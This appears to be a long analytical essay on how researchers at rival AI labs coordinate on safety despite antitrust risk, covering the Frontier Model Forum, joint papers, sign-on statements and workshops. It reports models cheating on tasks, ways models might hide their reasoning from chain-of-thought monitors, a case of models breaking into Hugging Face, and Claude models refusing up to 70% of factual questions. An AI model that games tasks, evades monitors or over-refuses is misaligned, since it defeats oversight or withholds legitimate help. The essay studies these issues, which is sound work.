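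Working through a go-between does not remove the fear of antitrust law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. By April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), three of them were using it to share information about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of their models without permission. Yet Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to talking about how to detect it. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. All of them wanted to stop the copying, so they did not hold back for lack of a common interest.

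The companies also have reasons to exaggerate the antitrust risk. It gives them a respectable excuse for not cooperating with a rival, and it supports their request for an exemption. Just Security's contributors accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries play a part too. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests. Even if the law allows a workshop, a cautious lawyer may still advise against attending.

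### What a host can do, and what it cannot

Trade associations and standards bodies have dealt with this problem for decades, and their usual precautions would suit a workshop. The host would send the agenda to the companies' lawyers beforehand and have a lawyer attend to stop any discussion that strays from it. It would bar commercial information, which for AI labs would include prices, customers, release dates and plans for unreleased models. It would ask participants for their own opinions, never for commitments on behalf of their employers, and would write the conclusions itself. Hosts of AI safety workshops have published little about their routines, so it is unclear how many take these precautions.

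These precautions sometimes require the host to keep out information that the discussion needs. Participants in a workshop on when to delay a dangerous model would learn most from hearing what the labs plan to release and when, but competitors should not share those plans with one another.

A host also cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful by acting as an intermediary. In 2015 a US appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although Apple had negotiated a separate contract with each. Felstead considers a similar arrangement for AI, in which each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, who tests their models and triggers pauses. He thinks this would be easier to defend than a direct agreement between the labs, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

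The Chatham House Rule gives no legal protection either. It is a promise between participants, and a court can order them to testify about what they heard.

The September lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, *Buist v. Anthropic*, shows that plaintiffs may not need such testimony to bring a case. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and say the four companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not wait for an exemption, and the day after that its policy chief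 confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the worry about legality proves the companies knew they were coordinating.

The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money, not that the safety concerns are fake, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. These are allegations, and the case concerns chief executives' plans for their products, not researchers' papers. But a signed paper is also a public statement, and a company lawyer who has read the complaint will probably read the next workshop draft more closely.

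A workshop paper doesn't bind the labs, which made it weak in the two-lab game but also protects the researchers who write it. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as commitments, verification and penalties for labs that don't comply, would also prove an agreement between competitors. A paper with none of them leaves each lab to decide for itself, and an independent decision does not violate section 1.

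### Proposals for an exemption

In July 2026 two senators and two members of the House, from both parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It lists six kinds of AI security risk, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, theft of models by China and three other named countries, and loss of the ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. The bill would let companies share information and help one another against these risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first. In court, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address these risks.

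The sponsors are following a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not block the sharing of information about cyberattacks, and a year later Congress wrote a protection for such sharing into law. Senators also sought to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

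Most antitrust specialists seem to oppose a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of those it quoted held that view. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and objected to asking officials to trade off competition against safety at all, since the next request might involve some other worthy cause.

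Guidance tells companies what the federal agencies will do, but it does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers in *Buist*, from suing. Only Congress could bar such suits.

Either change would matter most to labs that want to share details of attacks or jointly hold back a model. A workshop that produces recommendations needs an exemption much less. Its host would benefit mainly if company lawyers became quicker to let researchers attend and sign.

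## What happens when there is no neutral host?

Researchers at rival labs also cooperate when no university or think tank has called a meeting. Since 2023 they have published a research agenda, tested one another's models and worked through an industry body, and hundreds of them have signed public statements. These cases help to separate what a host contributes from what researchers can manage by themselves.

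### A research agenda without a workshop

Many current AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should use it as a safety check. An automated monitor would read the text and flag signs that the model intended harm, so that developers could block the action or investigate. This has worked in experiments, because models that cheat on a task often write something like "Let's hack" first.

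The paper gives two reasons to expect monitoring of a model's written reasoning to keep working. The first is that models have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row each time they produce a piece of text. To take a calculation further, a model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, as a person does with long division on paper. According to the paper, the worst things an AI could do, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would probably need this much planning. The second reason is that models tend to write down their reasoning even on easier tasks, when they don't need to. This is weaker protection, because a model might lose the habit or learn to hide its intentions.

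They call the opportunity fragile because ordinary commercial decisions could end it. Training that rewards only correct answers might make the text drift away from readable English. Training a model to produce nice-looking reasoning might teach it to leave out the incriminating parts, and training on the final answers could indirectly have the same effect. New designs might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read. They want developers to measure how well a monitor can follow each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, if the reasoning becomes unreadable partway through training, a lab might go back to an earlier version of the model.

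The paper's recommendations are cautious. It accepts that a developer might reasonably give up some readability for a large gain in safety. It makes no recommendation on whether users should see the chain of thought, since showing it could push companies to make it look harmless. It also warns that a clean chain of thought does not prove a model is safe.

The paper has 41 authors. Eleven worked for Google DeepMind, six for OpenAI, five for Anthropic, and one each for Meta, Amazon and two smaller AI companies. The other fifteen worked for a government body, nonprofits and universities. The DeepMind group includes Victoria Krakovna, who attended the Oxford workshop in 2017 but did not sign its report.

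Neither lead author worked for a lab. Tomek Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, which FAR.AI published, Korbak (2025) said that he and Balesni wrote the paper with advice from its three senior authors, Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Because each lab had one adviser and the drafting was done outside all three, no lab had to follow a competitor's lead. A workshop host serves much the same purpose, but here two researchers did so with no recorded meeting.

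They also worked quickly. Agenda papers with dozens of authors usually come after years of slow progress, when researchers want to change a field's direction. This one came four months after the phrase "chain-of-thought monitoring" first appeared in a research paper, in which Baker and others at OpenAI described their experiments with it in March 2025. One researcher had proposed the idea in a blog post in 2022, and others had tried it on an AI agent in 2023, but it attracted little further work until OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length in writing, in September 2024.

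The most likely explanation for the speed is that the authors were already talking to one another, probably in San Francisco and London. The author lists support this. Five of the nine people who wrote OpenAI's March paper are among the 41. Mikulik, the adviser from Anthropic, is also listed with Shah on a Google DeepMind safety report from April 2025, three months earlier. Hosts often bring together people who already know each other, but this group did not need one.

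The first page lacks the non-endorsement note found on the workshop papers. Korbak and colleagues instead state that their paper represents the views of the individual authors, but not necessarily those of their institutions. They could do this because the paper is short and covers one technical subject. Four more people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and an Anthropic researcher, are listed as "expert endorsers", a category between author and signatory that adds their names to the paper without involving them in the writing.

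Many of the leading researchers on the subject later met for a workshop in July 2026, the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some participants favoured a ban on designs that let a model reason at length without writing anything down. The 2025 paper had only suggested that developers think carefully before adopting such a design and document their decision. People may be bolder in a meeting than in print, or a year of rapid progress may have made them more worried.

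### Two labs without a go-between

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models directly in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards so the other could see how they behaved without them. The labs published their findings on the same day in August, less than three months after the tests began.

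Each lab found faults in the other's models. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, though they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better.

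The labs did not need a go-between, partly because they did not write anything together. Each published its own report about the other, so neither had to approve the other's wording. Each could also expect the same treatment it gave, which discouraged unfairness. And each could offer the other special access to a model, which no think tank could supply.

The method would be harder to extend to more labs because each pair would have to agree on access and safeguards. Five labs would need ten agreements, whereas a third party that tested all five would need only five. Readers also have to trust that two companies with a shared interest in looking responsible did not go easy on each other, and the criticisms they published are only partial reassurance.

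Direct contact about slowing AI progress went worse, because the plaintiffs in *Buist* used it against the companies. In September 2026, the month of that lawsuit, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Unlike tests of released models, an agreement on pace restricts what either lab may sell.

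### The industry's own body

The Frontier Model Forum does some of what a host does, but it isn't neutral, because the largest AI companies fund and direct it. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024. Meserole, who runs it, came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The forum holds workshops for its members' staff and outside experts, and publishes short briefs and technical reports on topics such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities and what a company's safety framework should contain.

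These documents carry the forum's name instead of individual authors' names. This suits the companies, because no employee has to defend a text personally and no lab appears to lead. But it makes the reports less informative, since outsiders cannot see which lab's experts wrote a passage or who stayed out. A member company's practice can become the forum's recommendation without readers knowing where it came from.

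The forum's members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information on threats and weaknesses in their systems. A university centre would find such sharing difficult to arrange, because a company will share these details only with a small group that has signed the same confidentiality terms and has the same reason to keep them. Even within the forum, antitrust worries limited what members would discuss about the copying of their models.

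### A sentence that hundreds can sign

A sign-on statement avoids most of the work of writing together. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which is 22 words long, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said at the time that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. None of the three lab heads who signed the statement had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter two months earlier, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

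Even this statement had an outside organiser, because the centre is a third party, though one with policy positions of its own. There was no meeting and there were no lead drafters in the usual sense, and signatories had to agree only on the one sentence.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, instead addresses the US government. Its signatories, who are lab employees, ask the government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

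Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that it had 1,134 signatories on launch day. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, which leaves 18 from all other companies. Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

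The total makes the support look more even than it was. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided the signatures by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. LinkedIn counts are rough, and many of those employees do not work on AI models, but the gap between Anthropic and the others is too large for these problems to explain.

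The signatories were unusually senior. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Workshop papers almost never get that kind of backing. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only big American lab conspicuously absent.

### Who wrote "Pacing the Frontier"?

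The organisers are easier to identify than the writers. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, though lab employees may have started it. The organisers evidently controlled some of the presentation, since an OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name but they decided to list him under his pseudonym.

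The only explanations of the statement's wording come from outsiders. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits three choices with widening support. The statement calls for preparation rather than action, uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "slowdown", and does not spell out the worst dangers. He thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He reads a reference to existing work on monitoring model releases as an attempt to win over the White House.

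Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, thought the statement was too soft. He objected that it opened with AI's benefits and used phrases such as "emerging risks", which could mean either today's security lapses or the end of humanity. He assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought over the text, a guess that the two official endorsements make plausible. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many people to sign.

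The comments that seventy signatories had left by launch day show how much disagreement the wording covers. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for a coordinated slowdown, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might become necessary. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because planning seemed better than panic. These comments partly serve the purpose of a non-endorsement note, and they are more informative because each signatory could explain what he or she meant by signing.

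They also provide direct evidence of motive, which is scarce for workshop papers. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agreed with the text. He rejected the suggestion that signatories wanted to hype their products or capture regulators, and vouched for the sincerity of those he knew. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. In the two-lab game, this raises each lab's estimate of the chance that its rival will act.

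But the signatories describe the harsher version of that game, in which racing ahead is each lab's best move whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem by its standard name, the prisoner's dilemma. Signatures cannot solve it, and the signatories did not expect them to. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, experts say the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. The researchers did not need a neutral party to sign, but they were asking for one to make any later agreement work.

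Addressing the government also lowered the legal risk, because a joint petition is generally lawful and this one contains no promise by any company. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed it, mentioned antitrust as an obstacle to an actual slowdown, not to the letter. Having employees sign also kept differences in commercial policy from blocking the petition. A few days earlier, companies had signed a public letter supporting open models, which anyone can download. As Willison noted, Anthropic did not sign that letter and published its own position three days later. Its staff and OpenAI's could still sign the same text on pacing.

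### What a host adds

The routes differ in what they ask of their participants.

| Route | Speed | What the text contains | Rival labs | Names | Outside party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop papers | Six months to a year after the meeting, in the cases with dates | Long analysis and many recommendations | Usually one to three | Mostly researchers and policy staff | The host |
| Korbak and colleagues, 2025 | Four months after the subject got its name | Three detailed recommendations on one technique | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon | Researchers, with some top executives | Both lead authors |
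| OpenAI and Anthropic tests, 2025 | Under three months | Test results in two separate reports | Two | Company reports | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Varies | Short guidance on common practices | Its members | None | None |
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | Not public | One sentence | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | Chief executives | The centre |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Not public | One request | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others | A chief executive, chief scientists and over 1,000 staff | Two nonprofits |

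Short texts tend to come out faster and carry more senior names. A chief executive can approve one sentence in an afternoon, while a hundred-page report would take days to read and give every company lawyer something to object to. The chain-of-thought paper is the exception. It makes detailed recommendations and has very senior authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Its subject was narrow, its authors knew the research, and measuring whether reasoning is readable is a small burden on a lab compared with delaying a product.

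In every text that named staff of three or more frontier labs, someone outside the labs had a leading part. Korbak and Balesni wrote the chain-of-thought paper, nonprofits organised both sign-on statements, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had a corresponding author from GovAI. The cases without an outsider are an exchange between two companies, which published separate reports, and an industry body whose documents nobody signs. This is a small set, and lab staff may well have written joint papers on purely technical matters without an outside lead. For safety recommendations to the industry, though, labs seem to need a third party more than they need a meeting.

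A meeting is worth the delay when the necessary people do not know one another. The Oxford workshop brought in specialists in drones and counterterrorism, whom a circle of AI researchers would probably not have thought to ask. The two recent texts written without a workshop drew on much the same circle. The chain-of-thought paper has 41 authors, and at least 16 of them share a name with someone on the launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier*, in most cases with the same employer. At least four of the seven company researchers who were in Oxford in 2017 also share a name with someone on that list, among them Krakovna and Jan Leike.

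Workshops also suit questions on which people disagree and need to explain why. Toner and colleagues could set out where their participants differed over the automation of AI research, so readers can follow the arguments. On the same subject, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had to agree on a request that both an advocate of a ban and a sceptic of pacing could accept, and they gave their reasons in separate comments. A workshop would mostly have added time to a narrow technical proposal among colleagues, an exchange of access between two labs, or a single request to a government.

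## What does the host decide?

Two hosts held workshops on the automation of AI research within months of each other. In April 2025, after the Safe AI Forum's workshop, Clymer and colleagues published a short paper reporting "general agreement" on two thresholds and four recommendations. CSET held its workshop that July. The following January, Toner and colleagues published five takeaways, including that experts disagree about how fast this automation will go and how much it will matter. They wrote that the discussions "did not settle on strong policy recommendations".

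The hosts' choices probably explain part of the difference. A host controls at least the question, the guest list, what people read beforehand, the rule on attribution, who drafts the paper, and whether the paper looks for consensus or reports disagreement. The hosts of two workshops on other subjects made different choices. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity consulted its guests and then wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* itself. For the meeting behind *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics invited critics of the big AI companies along with some of the companies' staff.

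| | Safe AI Forum | CSET | Berkeley | Columbia and Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which safeguards should developers have before AI automates AI research? | How far will AI automate AI research, and how could anyone tell? | Where should the limits on AI risk lie? | How can openness make AI safer? |
| Guests | 20 | Number not stated | 32 named, over two meetings | More than 45 |
| Text beforehand | A 2024 call for a "red line" | None on record | A public draft, before the second meeting | A 40-page background paper |
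| Names | Authors with employers, plus six guests | Authors, most with employers, plus six guests | Guests without employers | Authors and guests with employers |
| Lead drafters | One person from Redwood Research, one from the forum | Six organisers or drafters, four of them from CSET | Five people from the centre | Two people from Columbia, one from Mozilla |
| Result | Two thresholds, four recommendations | Two camps, a list of indicators, policy options | The authors' own thresholds | A research agenda and a map of safety tools |

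### The question

The Safe AI Forum's guests started from a rule that the forum had helped to launch. In March 2024 the forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted a meeting in Beijing with the Beijing Academy of AI. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They called for red lines that AI developers should not cross. One was that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. Clymer and colleagues observed that nobody had worked out what meaningful approval would require, and the workshop was meant to fill that gap. The forum had asked its guests how to deal with the danger, though they could have objected that it was remote.

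CSET started from an existing dispute over how much AI can improve AI. Two months before the workshop, Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a talk that FAR.AI published, listed this question as one of three open technical disagreements behind AI policy. She noted that Google had already used its Gemini model to speed up model training by 1%, but that bugs, poor research judgement and physical limits might slow further progress. The workshop report opens with the same contrast between observers who see the start of a self-improving loop and those who see a tool comparable to the spreadsheet.

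The difference in wording helps explain the difference in results, because people who disagree about whether something will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. Clymer and colleagues framed their recommendations as deadlines. Their first threshold comes when AI agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering, which they define as the point when giving up the agents would reduce the lab's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They recommend that by then developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and have tools that detect agents misusing the lab's computing power.

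The second threshold is more extreme. AI agents would cross it if they could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By the time agents cross this threshold, developers should be telling their home governments promptly about dangerous new capabilities, and should have security strong enough to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software. Clymer and colleagues say AI may never cross it.

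A sceptic can accept all of this. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units to build, takes two years, and would prevent 100 units of harm if AI automated AI research within those two years. Someone who thinks that has a 50% chance of happening expects a benefit of 50 and would start building now. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% expects a benefit of 5 and would wait. Both agree that the safeguard should exist by the time the automation arrives, so both could support the recommendation and discover that they disagree only when asked to fund it. Clymer and colleagues add that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, "so the time to act is now", which a sceptic has less reason to accept. They also describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

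A host that asks for forecasts brings out the disagreement directly. CSET's participants differed on how likely an extreme acceleration was and how to rank it among other risks. But they broadly agreed that it was possible and deserved preparation, which is close to what the Safe AI Forum's group had concluded.

The other two hosts also inherited their questions. Berkeley's came from promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the European Union said they would do the same before the next summit in France. Columbia and Mozilla had opened their series of meetings in October 2023 with a public letter in which more than 1,800 signatories declared that for AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". Their guests then discussed how open models and tools could make AI safer, and left to other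 meetings the question of whether some models are too dangerous to release openly.

### The guests

CSET invited people it knew disagreed with each other. Toner described the first session in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in February 2026. People who used AI in their own research explained how they did so, and four guests were soon arguing so hard that they continued through the coffee break. The four were Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

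Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and transforms the world within years. Kapoor co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Toner said the argument was "exactly what we were looking for".

The Safe AI Forum's guest list is harder to judge. Seven of the paper's thirteen authors work for the forum itself, Redwood Research, FAR.AI or Concordia AI, all of which exist to reduce risks from AI. The others work at a Montreal research institute and at Chinese universities and laboratories. Six more guests agreed to be thanked by name, without their employers listed, among them Tomek Korbak, who led the paper on chain-of-thought monitoring that summer. If all thirteen authors attended and the count of 20 includes the forum's own staff, only one guest is anonymous. But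 Clymer and colleagues do not say that every author attended. A sceptic like Kapoor may have been among the guests, but the paper does not attribute a sceptical position to anyone.

Clymer and colleagues say the workshop included people from industry. No author of the paper works for a US frontier lab, so any guests from those companies are not listed on it. The paper's four recommendations are all addressed to frontier developers.

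CSET may have had more success with the labs than its report shows. Toner and colleagues link only one author, Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft, to an AI company. They list Samuel Albanie, an evaluations researcher, without an employer. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he is a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. If he worked there when he signed, the report has authors from two competing developers, although a reader would know of only one. Leaving out his employer may have been a condition of his signing, or just his preference.

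CSET thanked six people who were unable to join the writing, including at least one lab employee. Four months before the workshop, Carlini (2025) announced in *Career Update* that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Another of the six, Daniel Freeman, is probably the person of that name listed as working at Anthropic since November 2023 in The Org's online staff directory (*Daniel Freeman*). Kapoor is an academic. Toner and colleagues give no employers for the other three, Jessica Ji, Jonas Sandbrink and Tammy Masterson.

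One Anthropic researcher, and probably two, contributed a good deal to the discussion, but neither signed. Anthropic may have refused permission, but two facts count against this. Kapoor is on the same list and had no company to ask. Carlini wrote the first draft of an essay that came out of the workshop and appeared two months before CSET's report, so Anthropic did not stop him from writing publicly on the subject. Anthropic might still have objected to a think tank's policy report, or Carlini might have preferred to spend his time on his own project.

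Columbia and Mozilla invited the widest mix of guests. The 20 authors include Will Hawkins of Google DeepMind, Joseph Spisak of Meta, Marie Pellat of the French AI developer Mistral, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation known for criticising large technology companies. The acknowledgements list another 28 participants, including Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, another prominent critic of the industry.

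The critics' influence is visible in the text. The authors name Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Scale AI as companies willing to supply their products for American national security work. They complain that organisations using such models for surveillance and targeting have not shown that the models are fit for those uses. As a warning, they cite civilian deaths in Gaza, where the military used other kinds of AI system. A Meta employee therefore co-signed a paper criticising a use of AI that Meta had agreed to.

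The critics had less influence over the paper's scope. The hosts wanted practical help for developers who build products on open models, so most of the paper is about tools such as content filters. It leaves military use, the effects of AI on work and the environment, and attacks by highly skilled adversaries for later research. The authors acknowledge that this left "important risks and known harms unaddressed". One of their five research priorities, a broader account of harms, reflects the critics' concerns, but few of the recommendations that developers could use straight away do.

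### What people read beforehand

Before the Columbia meeting, a working group of twelve spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper. The meeting lasted one day and had more than 45 participants. About a quarter of the people involved had therefore settled much of the vocabulary and structure before the others arrived. A large group probably can't produce anything in a day without this kind of preparation, but it gives the working group far more influence than the other guests. The published paper does not show which ideas came from the working group and which came from the meeting.

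Berkeley gave its guests a draft to criticize. The authors published this first version soon after the November roundtable and collected criticism at the December workshop. The first version covered deliberate misuse of dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons. The final version, published in February 2025, added harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and economic losses from automation, and three case studies. The authors say that the workshop "greatly influenced" the revision, but they also credit a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which was published three days after the workshop.

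Only in this case, of the four, can outsiders compare a public draft with the finished paper. The comparison suggests that a draft need not limit discussion to what the host has already thought of, if the host is willing to change the scope.

CSET does not mention a background paper, but earlier literature partly served as one. Toner and colleagues took from Clymer and colleagues the idea that automation increases risk in two ways: people understand and control less of the research, and they have less time to react to new capabilities. The workshop then "affirmed these two concerns". Because CSET had started from this part of the Safe AI Forum's analysis, the two groups' agreement about the sources of risk is weaker evidence than if CSET's participants had reached the same view independently.

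### Who can be quoted

CSET held its workshop under the Chatham House Rule. Toner told the podcast that she felt free to name the four people who argued through the break only because they had since written about the discussion themselves. The rule let lab employees describe work that their employers do not advertise. One employee of a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand new training environments, in which future models would practise tasks, far more than he could have made alone. Toner and colleagues could publish his account but not the company's name.

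They also cite private conversations, some at the workshop, as confirmation that lab staff use AI heavily and that the companies' accounts are more than marketing. Readers have to take this on trust, since they cannot tell who the speakers were or what they had to gain.

The larger loss is information about who held which view. Toner and colleagues describe two clusters of opinion but don't say how many people were in each or where they worked. If most of the lab employees expected rapid automation and most of the academics did not, that would be worth knowing, because the lab employees might have better evidence or might have more reason to believe in their own products. The rule would have allowed a count by type of employer, as long as the groups were large enough to hide individuals.

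Interviews avoid some of these problems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, weeks after CSET's workshop on the same subject. The researchers came from universities and from labs including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An interviewer can ask everyone the same questions and count the answers, and nobody has to speak in front of a competitor or sign a joint text. But people interviewed separately cannot press one another on why they disagree, which was much of the point of CSET's meeting.

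### Who drafts

People from the host organisation led or shared the drafting in all four cases. At Berkeley they did all of it, which left them free to make blunt criticisms that lab employees would have found hard to sign. The five authors argue that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities at the expense of present harms. They point out that Anthropic set its limit for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the level of a human expert, and they recommend a much lower limit, for example halfway to expert level, especially for models that anyone will be able to download.

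Guests have less protection under this design. Berkeley's list of participants includes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. His presence shows that the authors consulted the industry, but the paper doesn't indicate what he told them. A hurried reader could mistake the participants for supporters despite the non-endorsement note.

CSET's drafters used their position with some restraint, perhaps too much. On the podcast, interviewer Nathan Labenz asked about a view he seldom heard, that AI progress may level off at a point well above human ability. Toner replied that this was close to her own default expectation. She had also found it useful to ask three separate questions about AI progress: how long the slow start lasts, how steep the climb is, and how high the ceiling is. She said people tend to give either the dramatic answer to all three or the cautious answer to all three, but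 the climb could be steep and the ceiling low.

None of this went into the report. It describes one camp that expects superintelligence and another that expects AI to plateau while still falling short of people in some key areas. Its lead author belongs to neither camp. By modestly leaving out her own view, she may have made the field look more polarised than it was. A host that claims to report a discussion faces an awkward choice, because including its own view would invite suspicion and leaving it out omits one of the positions in the room.

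The drafters also influenced the report in less obvious ways. The guests generated and ranked a long list of possible signs of how far the automation had gone, and the report prints a selection. The diagrams of two of the possible paths for AI research are adapted from a September LinkedIn post by Kapoor, a participant who did not join the writing. Some reviewers who were new to the subject cited studies in which company AI projects failed or AI tools made programmers slower. In response, the drafters added a passage acknowledging that the evidence is mixed and explaining that AI researchers are unusually well placed to benefit because they know the models' strengths and can adapt the models to their own work.

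### Consensus or reported disagreement

Clymer and colleagues say they are "highly uncertain" whether self-improving AI will lead to rapid progress, and that they do not know whether the spread of powerful AI would help attackers or defenders more. They propose no measurement for their second threshold. But they always express their doubts as "we", so a reader cannot tell whether everyone in the group was unsure, or whether half were convinced and the other half thought the idea fanciful. They also do not explain how they established "general agreement", for example by a vote or because nobody objected.

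Toner and colleagues separate the positions. They found that people talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works, and they describe four:

- AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and the boost grows from 20% to 10 times, 100 times and beyond.
- AI does a growing share of the research, but the gains are too small to feed on themselves, and progress levels off early.
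- AI speeds up some tasks, such as writing code, while the tasks it cannot do hold back the whole process.
- AI takes over existing tasks, but progress keeps creating new ones that only people can do.

The third picture relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI did a share *f* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. With half the work automated, it would go twice as fast; with 90%, ten times; with 99%, a hundred times. Someone who thinks automation will stall at 90% and someone who thinks it will reach 100% would therefore predict the same speed all the way to 90%, so they could watch the same evidence for years without either having to change their mind.

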